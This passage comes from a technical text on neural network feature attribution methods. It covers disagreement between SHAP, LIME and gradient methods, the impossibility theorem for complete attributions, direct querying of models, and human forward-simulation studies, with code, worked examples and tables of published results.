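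An explanation can be correct for one network even if retrained copies give different explanations. A lender who must explain a decision needs the explanation of the network that made it, even if a retrained copy would have used other features. But a researcher who says that a gene matters for a disease is making a claim about the data, and should check that the gene ranks high across several networks. Because SHAP values are additive across models, averaging the networks' values, computed with the same background data, explains their average output but not any single network.

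### Switching to another method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought that attribution sizes were not comparable across methods, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

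Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four are shares of the top k features:

- Feature agreement counts the features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts those that also have the same position.
- Sign agreement counts those that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two measures use features that the user chooses. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

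"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to several models, including an MLP with four hidden layers trained on criminal justice data with seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation between their feature rankings was negative for multiple defendants. The paper increased the number of samples until the results settled, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement. Disagreement was worse for a network that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

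High agreement can also be misleading. The criminal justice data has only seven features, so two random top-five lists would share about 71% of their features on average, and always at least 60%. A user should compare any overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

The pattern of disagreement suggests that many of the methods were measuring different things. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The first pair measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, while the second also multiplies by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. This multiplication can reverse the ranking of features even in a linear model.

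The choice of features also affects how closely explanations agree. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that a single method can give conflicting explanations if the user changes the replacement values or the patch size.

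*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes several checks before calling two methods inconsistent. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then compares their baselines and how they fill in absent features. Next, the user compares each result with one from a much larger number of samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where the treatment of absent features and interactions makes little difference, so that the explanations agree.

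Another response is to train the network so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This may be useful before deployment, but it produces a different network, so it can't settle a disagreement about one already in use. Agreement is also weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the network, because two methods can share a fault, such as relying on unrealistic inputs.

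Practitioners rarely had a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they encountered such conflicts in their work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. When shown conflicting explanations, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time, often because of its theory or its popularity for tabular data.

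### Reporting a spread

A single SHAP run gives one result from a range of possible results, so a report should give that range. This is Hwang and colleagues' summary of five runs for the loan applicant described at the start.

| Feature | Median value | Range of values | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
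| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

As an illustrative rule, Hwang and colleagues count a feature as stable if it reaches the top three in at least four runs. No feature did so for this applicant. This is unusual, since the median applicant in the dataset had three stable features. Each range still lies above zero, so these six features keep the same direction in every run, even though their order changes.

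The code below produces the same kind of summary. `f` returns one output per row, `x` is the input and `X_train` holds the training data.

```
import numpy as np
import shap

runs = []
for seed in range(5):
    background = shap.sample(X_train, 100, random_state=seed)
    runs.append(shap.KernelExplainer(f, background).shap_values(x))
runs = np.array(runs)

ranks = (-np.abs(runs)).argsort(axis=1).argsort(axis=1) + 1
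median = np.median(runs, axis=0)
low, high = runs.min(axis=0), runs.max(axis=0)
best, worst = ranks.min(axis=0), ranks.max(axis=0)
top3 = (ranks <= 3).mean(axis=0)
```

The range of five runs is not a confidence interval. A sixth run has a one in three chance of giving a feature a value outside it. If SHAP evaluates every subset of features, the average of the five runs equals the result of one run with all 500 background rows, so the average is a better main figure to report than the result of any single run.

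The report should also include the number of background rows and subsets, the seeds, the encoding and whether the network was the same throughout. The spread from new background rows does not measure variation after retraining, which should be reported on a separate line if the conclusion concerns the data. Two features that keep swapping ranks are better listed as tied. For this applicant, the report could state that savings, checking account status and credit amount all raised the predicted risk, but that the runs do not establish which mattered most.

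## Inferring what a network would do from an attribution

An attribution can be faithful and repeatable and still lead a reader to a false conclusion about the network. When both inputs of the XOR network are on and the background is (0, 0), SHAP and integrated gradients correctly assign each input an attribution of 0 on every run, yet switching off either input changes the output from 0 to 1.

People often read attributions to find out what the network would do with a different input. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's predicted risk would fall if their blood pressure did. The doctor would have to infer the effect of lowering blood pressure from an attribution such as "blood pressure contributed 0.2", and that inference is often wrong.

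### Zeros, signs and sizes

A feature with an attribution of 0 can still affect the prediction. In the XOR network at (1, 1), each input has an attribution of 0 because its effects cancel, yet changing either input alone changes the output. Many readers take an attribution of 0 to mean that the feature has no effect. Even *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), which criticises the use of attributions in lending, lists it as a property of attributions that a feature with a value of 0 can change arbitrarily without changing the prediction.

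Averaging over many predictions doesn't make this inference safe. Suppose the data contain only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers, and also serve as the background. Each input's SHAP value is then 0 on every row, although the network uses both inputs. The output is also 0 on all the real rows, so ignoring an input would do no harm on them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a more worrying example, with data on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point.

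They propose shuffling each column separately before running SHAP, then averaging the absolute values. They prove that a feature with an average of 0 does not affect the output for any combination of values that shuffling could produce, and that a small average limits the error from dropping the feature. The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values. In the two-row example, shuffling produces all four input pairs, and each input's average rises from 0 to 0.25.

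A positive attribution does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output. Suppose a network computes XOR, with x1 on and x2 off. SHAP with all four input pairs as background gives each input 0.25, but switching x2 on lowers the output from 1 to 0. The attribution to x2 is positive because x2 being off contributes to the output of 1. Similarly, in a linear model, a feature with a weight of −1 and a value 2 below its average gets an attribution of +2, although raising it would lower the output.

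Comparing with a baseline of zero doesn't solve the problem either. At (0.75, 0.5), the XOR network outputs 0.75, and integrated gradients from (0, 0) attribute 0.45 to x1 and 0.30 to x2. But a small increase in either input lowers the output, because the inputs already add up to more than 1.

Published papers can encourage this misreading. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output of the model", here a patient's risk. That is reasonable if "the feature" means the patient's current value compared with the baseline, but a surgeon could easily take it to mean that a higher value brings a higher risk.

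The largest attribution may belong to a feature that can't change the prediction by itself. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four on/off features, all off, and an output of 0. Switching on feature 2, 3 or 4 changes the output to 1, while switching on feature 1 leaves it at 0. Feature 1 still gets the largest Shapley value because it affects the average output when other features are unknown. If only features 2 and 3 are known, the average output is 0.25, and learning that feature 1 is off raises it to 0.5. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds cases where a relevant feature gets a value of exactly 0 and an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

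Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are misleading measures of importance, which is true for someone who wants to know which features could change this prediction. But a Shapley value measures how much a feature moves the average output when only some of the features are known, and feature 1 does move it.

A large attribution also doesn't show that a feature is related to the outcome in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which help a model without having any statistical association with the target. For example, one sensor might record a signal plus noise and another only the noise. A network can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first, so SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give the noise sensor some importance. These attributions correctly reflect the network's use of the noise sensor, even though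 the noise doesn't predict the signal.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of attribution methods and a moderately flexible class of models, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the input.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the condition on the attributions' total. Linearity here is a property of the method and not of the network. What the proof needs from it is that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, g₁(x₁) + … + g_m(x_m), each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Together, the two conditions fix the attribution of feature j in such a model:

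a_j = g_j(x_j) − average of g_j over the background

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The formula depends on the value of g_j at the input and its average over the background, but not on its slope at the input. The three small ReLU networks below, each with a single input x, show the consequence at x = 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Attribution, background 0 | Attribution, background 0.9 | Effect of raising x above 1 |
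|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Output rises |
| 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | Output falls |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

With a background of 0, all three networks have the same output and the same attribution, so a reader can't tell from these numbers whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The attribution can also take other values without any change in the behaviour near x = 1. For example, if a network keeps its shape above 0.5 but outputs −4 at x = 0, the attribution becomes 5.

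The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a reader uses a rule to turn attributions into a yes or no answer to a question such as "Would a small increase in this feature raise the output?"

1. Take one model for which the right answer is yes and another for which it is no.
2. Keep both models as they are near the input, so the right answers stay the same.
3. Change each model further away, one feature at a time, until both get the same attributions.
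4. The rule now has to treat the two models alike. If it answers yes with probability q, it is right about one model with probability q and about the other with probability 1 − q.

The rule's sensitivity is its chance of correctly answering yes, and its specificity is its chance of correctly answering no. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model for which the rule does worst. Sensitivity therefore can't exceed q and specificity can't exceed 1 − q, which gives the bound

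specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so guessing reaches the bound. Using a more elaborate rule or computing the attributions more precisely can't improve on this.

The proof assumes that the question is about behaviour near the input and that the background lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the models can change in one place without changing in another. ReLU networks with enough hidden units can do this because they can join straight pieces of different slopes.

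Completeness is a large part of the problem. The third network in the table is flat around x = 1, so an attribution of purely local effects would have to be 0, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires it to be 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no method can combine completeness with a local rule of this kind. Completeness also fails without a baseline. If a model always outputs 3, no feature has any effect, so the attributions should all be 0 and can't add up to 3.

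### Tests on trained networks

The proof relies on awkward networks that training might rarely produce. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, some tabular and some made up of images. They tested whether attributions could show which way to move a feature to get a desired change in the output, and whether they could show if a feature mattered to the output at all.

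SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance on both questions. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data. Neither has to be complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and both measure the network's response around the input more directly. No method beat chance by much on image data.

These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, since nobody had designed the networks to make attribution methods fail. The test questions concern changes near the input, while SHAP's values compare the input with a background that may be far away, so the results don't show that SHAP computes its values wrongly.

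*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions on probes, which are small classifiers that read features extracted from a language model's internal activity by sparse autoencoders. The study compared the attributions with the effects of changing the features directly, and most of the links between the two disappeared after statistical correction. Agreement between attribution methods did not predict agreement with the actual effects, so checking SHAP against integrated gradients would not have shown whether SHAP was accurate.

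Attributions for single inputs kept some advantage in predicting the direction of an effect, but averaging them over many inputs removed it. Their apparent advantage in ranking features by importance came from how active the features were. The methods also did well above chance at finding sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but failed to locate sentiment that they had deleted. A method may therefore pass a test of direction and fail one of importance, or the reverse.

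### Assumptions that make an attribution informative

The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a flexible class, but a rule could still be right about most of the networks that people train. Stronger assumptions about the model can restore the guarantee. For example, if the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its background average gives the exact weight, as long as that difference isn't 0.

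Using a background closer to the input also helps. In the table above, a background of 0.9 gives the three networks attributions of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which correctly distinguish a rising, a falling and a flat output. This works because all three outputs are straight lines from 0.9 to some distance past 1. The attribution could still mislead the reader if a network had another bend just above 1.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the argument to more kinds of explanation. They start with the class of functions the user thinks the model could be. The model's prediction rules out every function that gives a different output for the input being explained, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it has some chance of ruling out patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that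 would be possible without it.

| Explanation | Classes for which it is uninformative | Classes for which it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size | Functions with a limit on the gradient's size and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP with independent filling | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a limit on their depth |
| Anchor, a rule such as "income above 50,000" that usually gives the same class | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with limited depth, or of any depth if the rule has no exceptions |
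| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest one | Trees of any depth and continuous functions | Trees with limited depth, and functions with a limit on how fast the output changes, if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |

Gradients fail in the first row because adding tiny ripples to a nearly straight function can give it any gradient at a given point without noticeably changing its outputs elsewhere. Similar results hold for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks. A counterfactual is a single input with a different class, which gives no information about its neighbours. It is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, since every closer input must then have the original class, but the search algorithms in practical software don't guarantee this.

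Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for flexible function classes hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors they hold only if the rules don't overlap. Adjusting a function in an arbitrarily small part of the input space is enough to satisfy each explanation, which leaves the function unconstrained elsewhere.

However, extra information about the model can make a big difference. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone with a score above 0, and a counterfactual has a score of 0.2. If the user also knows that the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every input less than 0.1 from the counterfactual is also accepted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. Reporting these assumptions makes clear what the attribution means, but predicting the network's behaviour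 also requires a fact about the network, such as this limit on how fast its score changes.

Günther and colleagues use a strict definition, based on what a user can rule out for certain. Most people would settle for good evidence, but the researchers leave a probabilistic version to future work. This strictness may be why gradients can be uninformative for differentiable functions in theory and still beat chance on tabular data in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. Trained networks are probably smoother than the theory allows for, but a user can't assume this about a particular network without checking.

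These results hold even when an honest provider computes the explanation perfectly. A dishonest developer can also build a model whose explanations conceal a feature it uses.

Günther and colleagues say that, despite their results, post-hoc explanations can still serve as a rough guide for exploring data or debugging code. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends them more strongly and criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined them perfectly. The argument is persuasive when a wrong lead wastes an hour of work, but weaker when a loan applicant spends a year changing something the model doesn't respond to. It also doesn't address the theorem, which concerns the conclusions readers draw, not whether the methods are perfect.

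### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on inputs chosen to find out. For example, one might want to know whether switching off x1 would change the XOR network's output at (1, 1). Running the network once, at (0, 1), shows that the output would change from 0 to 1. SHAP with a background of (0, 0) also uses the output at (0, 1), but combines it with the outputs for the other three input pairs and gives both x1 and x2 an attribution of 0.

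For inputs that can take any value, the user tries several values of a feature and keeps the others fixed:

```
import numpy as np

def effect(j, values):
    rows = np.tile(x, (len(values), 1)).astype(float)
    rows[:, j] = values
    return f(rows) - f(x[None, :])
```

With `f` and `x` as in the earlier code, start at (0.75, 0.5) and change only x1. The output rises by 0.1 when x1 is lowered to 0.65 and falls by 0.1 when x1 is raised to 0.85, even though x1's attribution is positive.

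The number of queries needed depends on how hard the effect is to find. Suppose a feature changes the output for 40% of the values in the range of interest. The probability that five random queries all miss the effect is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the effect instead requires changing ten features together, each to a value within 40% of its range, it appears in only about 0.01% of the space. A 90% chance of finding it then requires about 22,000 queries, which is still fewer than the 102,400 outputs needed to compute exact SHAP values for ten features and 100 background rows.

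A change found by the queries certainly exists, but failing to find one is only evidence that there is none. Users should therefore report how many values they tried and over what range.

Cheon and colleagues apply direct querying to rejected loan applicants. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of allowed changes to it that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or none leads to approval, but reducing it to one doesn't, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. The applicant can't change their age, so age scores 0. The method also accounts for knock-on effects, such as the applicant getting older as their account history grows longer.

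They compared these scores with SHAP and LIME on three lending datasets. The models were logistic regressions and tree ensembles, not neural networks, and each explanation listed up to four features. For a logistic regression on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations listed no feature that could change the outcome by itself.

Those figures sound worse than they are, because only 41.0% of the rejected applicants could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature. SHAP listed such a feature for 22.7% of applicants, a little over half of those who had one, and LIME did so for 7.3%. SHAP did worse on the German Credit data, where 74.2% of the rejected applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but its lists did not include a suitable feature for any of them. Leaving out features that people can't change, such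 as age, raised SHAP's figure to 34.9%.

Even a feature that can change the outcome may not do so in the expected direction. In a further test with a tree ensemble, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. An explanation meant to help these applicants should therefore include the values that work, not just name "income" or "credit utilisation".

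Testing one feature at a time has limits too. The XOR network outputs 0 at (1, 1), and changing either input alone gives 1. Each input therefore has a responsiveness score of 1 if the target output is 1, but changing both gives 0 again. In the FICO data, 36.8% of the rejected applicants needed to change at least two features together, and 22.2% could not change the outcome at all. Cheon and colleagues recommend warning the first group that changes may work only in combination. For the second group, they recommend telling the developers or regulators instead of sending the applicants a list of reasons.

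## Testing whether people can predict a network from its explanations

The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee, but people might still learn enough from explanations to predict an ordinary trained network most of the time. Forward simulation tests this by having people study examples of a network's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict outputs they haven't been shown. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the network's output when the input changes. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a version in which people change the input themselves to try to get a different output.

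Researchers treat correct predictions as evidence of understanding because someone who understands how a network decides should be able to predict its output. The test also has an objective answer, which is the network's actual output. If a network classifies a husky as a wolf, the correct prediction is "wolf". But prediction is only one part of understanding, and a badly designed test may not measure it.

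### The controls a fair test needs

An explanation can reveal the prediction people are being asked to make. Exact SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who knows the average can work out the prediction without knowing the rule. For the XOR network at (1, 1), with all four input pairs as background, the average is 0.5 and each input's SHAP value is −0.25, so the prediction is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

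In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict the output of an MLP or a tree ensemble from five features, either with a LIME or SHAP explanation on the screen or with none. Nearly everyone who saw bars for and against each class seemed to add them up roughly and choose the side with the larger total, so a high score would show only that people can read the bar chart.

In the more informative trials, which had no explanations, people who had practised with explanations generally did better than people who had never seen any, so they had apparently learned something about the models. However, they had also predicted each practice example twice, before and after seeing the explanation, so the extra practice may account for part of the gain.

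Hiding the explanations during the test prevents the leak, but people can still score well without relying on them. They can learn from the examples alone, so the test needs a comparison group that sees the same examples without explanations. They may also know the subject. If a network is right 90% of the time, a person who always gives the true answer will predict the network's answer 90% of the time, so some tests use equal numbers of the network's right and wrong answers. People must also answer every question, because a method that produces narrow rules could look good if they skipped the inputs its rules didn't cover.

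What people can see when they predict determines what a good score means:

| What people see | What a high score suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A new input with its own explanation | They can use the explanation to work out the output | The explanation contains the answer |
| A new input alone, after training with explanations | They learned something that carries over to other inputs | Extra practice or knowledge of the subject |
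| A changed input, with the explanation of the original | They can infer the effect of a change | Guessing that small changes rarely matter |

A correct explanation can lower people's scores in a counterfactual test if they take an attribution of 0 to mean that changing the feature would have no effect.

### LIME and other methods on text and tables

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) was the first study to combine most of these controls. Its 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some were tested twice, and together they made 2,166 predictions about two networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative. The other, an MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units, predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

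In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The test measured the change in accuracy between the two rounds. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them.

The table combines both tests. It shows the change in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval.

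| Method | Film reviews (62.7% correct before explanations) | Census data (70.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same class) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype (the most similar known example) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary (steps to an input with the other class) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

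In this comparison, only LIME on the census data gave a clear improvement (p = 0.014). If none of the methods had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time, so even this result needs repeating. In a separate breakdown by type of test, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. The intervals are wide, so the other methods may also help, but by too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

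One of the film reviews shows how an attribution can fail. The network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. LIME gave its five chosen words weights smaller than 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91, which suggests that no word mattered much. But changing several words, including three of those five, turned the prediction negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after students had seen an explanation, and no explanation method improved accuracy over the first round.

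Students saw the same examples again in the second round, and no group studied them a second time without explanations. The repetition probably didn't inflate the results much, since accuracy hardly changed for several of the methods.

### Heatmaps on photographs

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by assigning each person to only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed responses from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, people saw five training images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images shown without heatmaps. They could look back at the training images, so the test depended less on memory.

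One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps that were made without the network and highlighted visually striking parts of the picture, to check whether any heatmap would help simply by making people look harder. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. Bold marks results significantly better than with no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
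|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Made without the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | **85** | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | **83** | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | **74** | **85** | 56 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | **75** | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | **82** | 83 | 54 |

Heatmaps helped most with the huskies and wolves, where the network had learned to use the background, such as snow. A person who sees the background highlighted can guess the rule. No method helped with the foxes, although the heatmaps scored no worse on a deletion test than in the other tasks. Higher deletion scores did not go with better predictions by people, and in the other two tasks they may even have gone with worse ones.

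Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts. If the heatmap highlights the ears for both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the network uses their length, shape or colour. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the study had only three tasks, which also differed in many other ways.

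The comparison also can't isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods' heatmaps differ in detail and sharpness. A method might help people more just because its heatmaps are simpler. To isolate the effect of correctness, an experiment has to change how correct a heatmap is while keeping its appearance the same.

### How correct a heatmap has to be

Baer, Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They made each 200-point curve by adding a peak or valley, 30 points wide, to a randomly wandering line. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The wandering line had its own peaks and valleys, which made the added one hard to spot.

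A heatmap over the curve marked the region the AI had supposedly used. It didn't show whether the feature there was a peak or a valley, so people could see the heatmap during the test without being given the answer. Baer and colleagues varied the heatmap's correctness by shifting the highlighted region sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true feature. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing at every level to make the heatmaps look alike.

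Each person saw only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, each followed by the AI's answer, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give an average accuracy of .5.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
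| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not detectably drop between the 70% and 55% groups, and the data rule out a drop as large as .10, or two more errors in 20 trials. This may be because accuracy was already near chance. Guessing on 20 trials gives a standard deviation of about .11, close to those in the two lowest groups.

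The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was .066, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. If the true drop is .066, an experiment would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It is therefore still unclear whether improving an already good explanation helps anyone, which is the question that matters most to developers.

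The average of .690 is also misleading, because few people scored close to it. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people reached an accuracy of at least .8, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Many of the rest stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above .75. Poor heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

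Afterwards, people described in their own words what the AI used to tell the classes apart. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted accurately, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, such as an overall trend, and 2 gave no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to match shapes under the highlighted region with classes without thinking of it as a rule. A good forward simulation score therefore doesn't show that a person could explain the network to someone else.

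Conversely, some people named the rule but did not reach .8. This was true of 9 of the 17 who named it with 85% correct heatmaps, perhaps because they knew what to look for but the heatmap pointed slightly to one side of it. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, six people described only the highlighted areas and not the curve beneath, so they may not have understood how to read the display.

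The experiment used no real network or explanation method, which was necessary to set the correctness of the explanations exactly. But real attributions go wrong in more ways than shifting sideways, and real networks seldom follow a rule as simple as "peak or valley". The 85% is a share of overlap, so it can't be compared with a score from a deletion test. Since the simulated AI was never wrong, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a correct explanation reveals a bad rule.

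There was also no group without explanations, so the results show that correct heatmaps are better than badly misplaced ones, but not how much better they are than no heatmaps. The results also can't show whether the heatmaps merely failed to help people at 70% and 55% or made them do worse.

### Feeling that one understands

As heatmaps became less correct, people's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people shown fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share fell to 40% when heatmaps were 70% correct, and to 37% when they were 55% correct and people's accuracy was .525. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when heatmaps were fully correct (.28 to .43, depending on the question), but for most questions there was almost no correlation when they weren't.

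The ratings were least informative for the explanations that most needed checking, which is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations with a questionnaire. On the census data, Hase and Bansal's students gave the combination of all four methods an average of 5.1 out of 7 for showing why the network made its prediction. This was the second-highest rating, but the combination raised the students' accuracy in predicting the network's output by only 0.3 points. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions, although the data could not rule out a small link.

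Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured how predictable people felt a program was separately from how well they predicted its output. They gave 200 people 20 examples from a program that judges the mood of a sentence by adding up a score for each word, then asked them to predict its output for new sentences. The program is simple enough for its explanations to be exactly right. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how well they predicted it. Adding randomness made their predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable.

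The lack of any improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 25 people saw each type of explanation and the displays showed how much a word counted but not in which direction. People's sense of the program's predictability was related to their accuracy, but those who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well.

Many experiments measure only people's own ratings of their understanding or trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated both higher when charts from explanation methods came with text written by a language model. Fluent text could raise these ratings even if it doesn't help people predict the network's behavior.

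### AI stand-ins for people

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained small models to take Hase and Bansal's forward test. After 16 training examples, the models were right 94.2% of the time with LIME and 82.3% without explanations, compared with 81.9% and 70.7% for people. The methods ranked in the same order for the models as for people. However, the models received each test input together with its explanation, so they may have learned to read the answer from LIME's weights. The students in Hase and Bansal's forward test couldn't do this.

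Bin Rawshan and colleagues instead built a model of human reasoning that has limited memory and attention and uses strategies that 20 students had described to them. The model's average accuracy closely followed that of the people in their experiment across conditions, but they had fitted it to those same people's answers. They recommend using the model to choose which experiments to run, but still testing real people before drawing conclusions.

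Language models now usually stand in for people in these tests, especially when the model under study is itself a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used one to compare SHAP with explanations that models write themselves. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An approximate form of SHAP found the sentence or word in the passage that most affected each answer, and a template introduced it with text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

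GPT-5-mini then acted as the judge. From a question and the model's answer, it predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 question pairs.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
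| Most important sentence (SHAP) | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word (SHAP) | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| SHAP result rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's reasons, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

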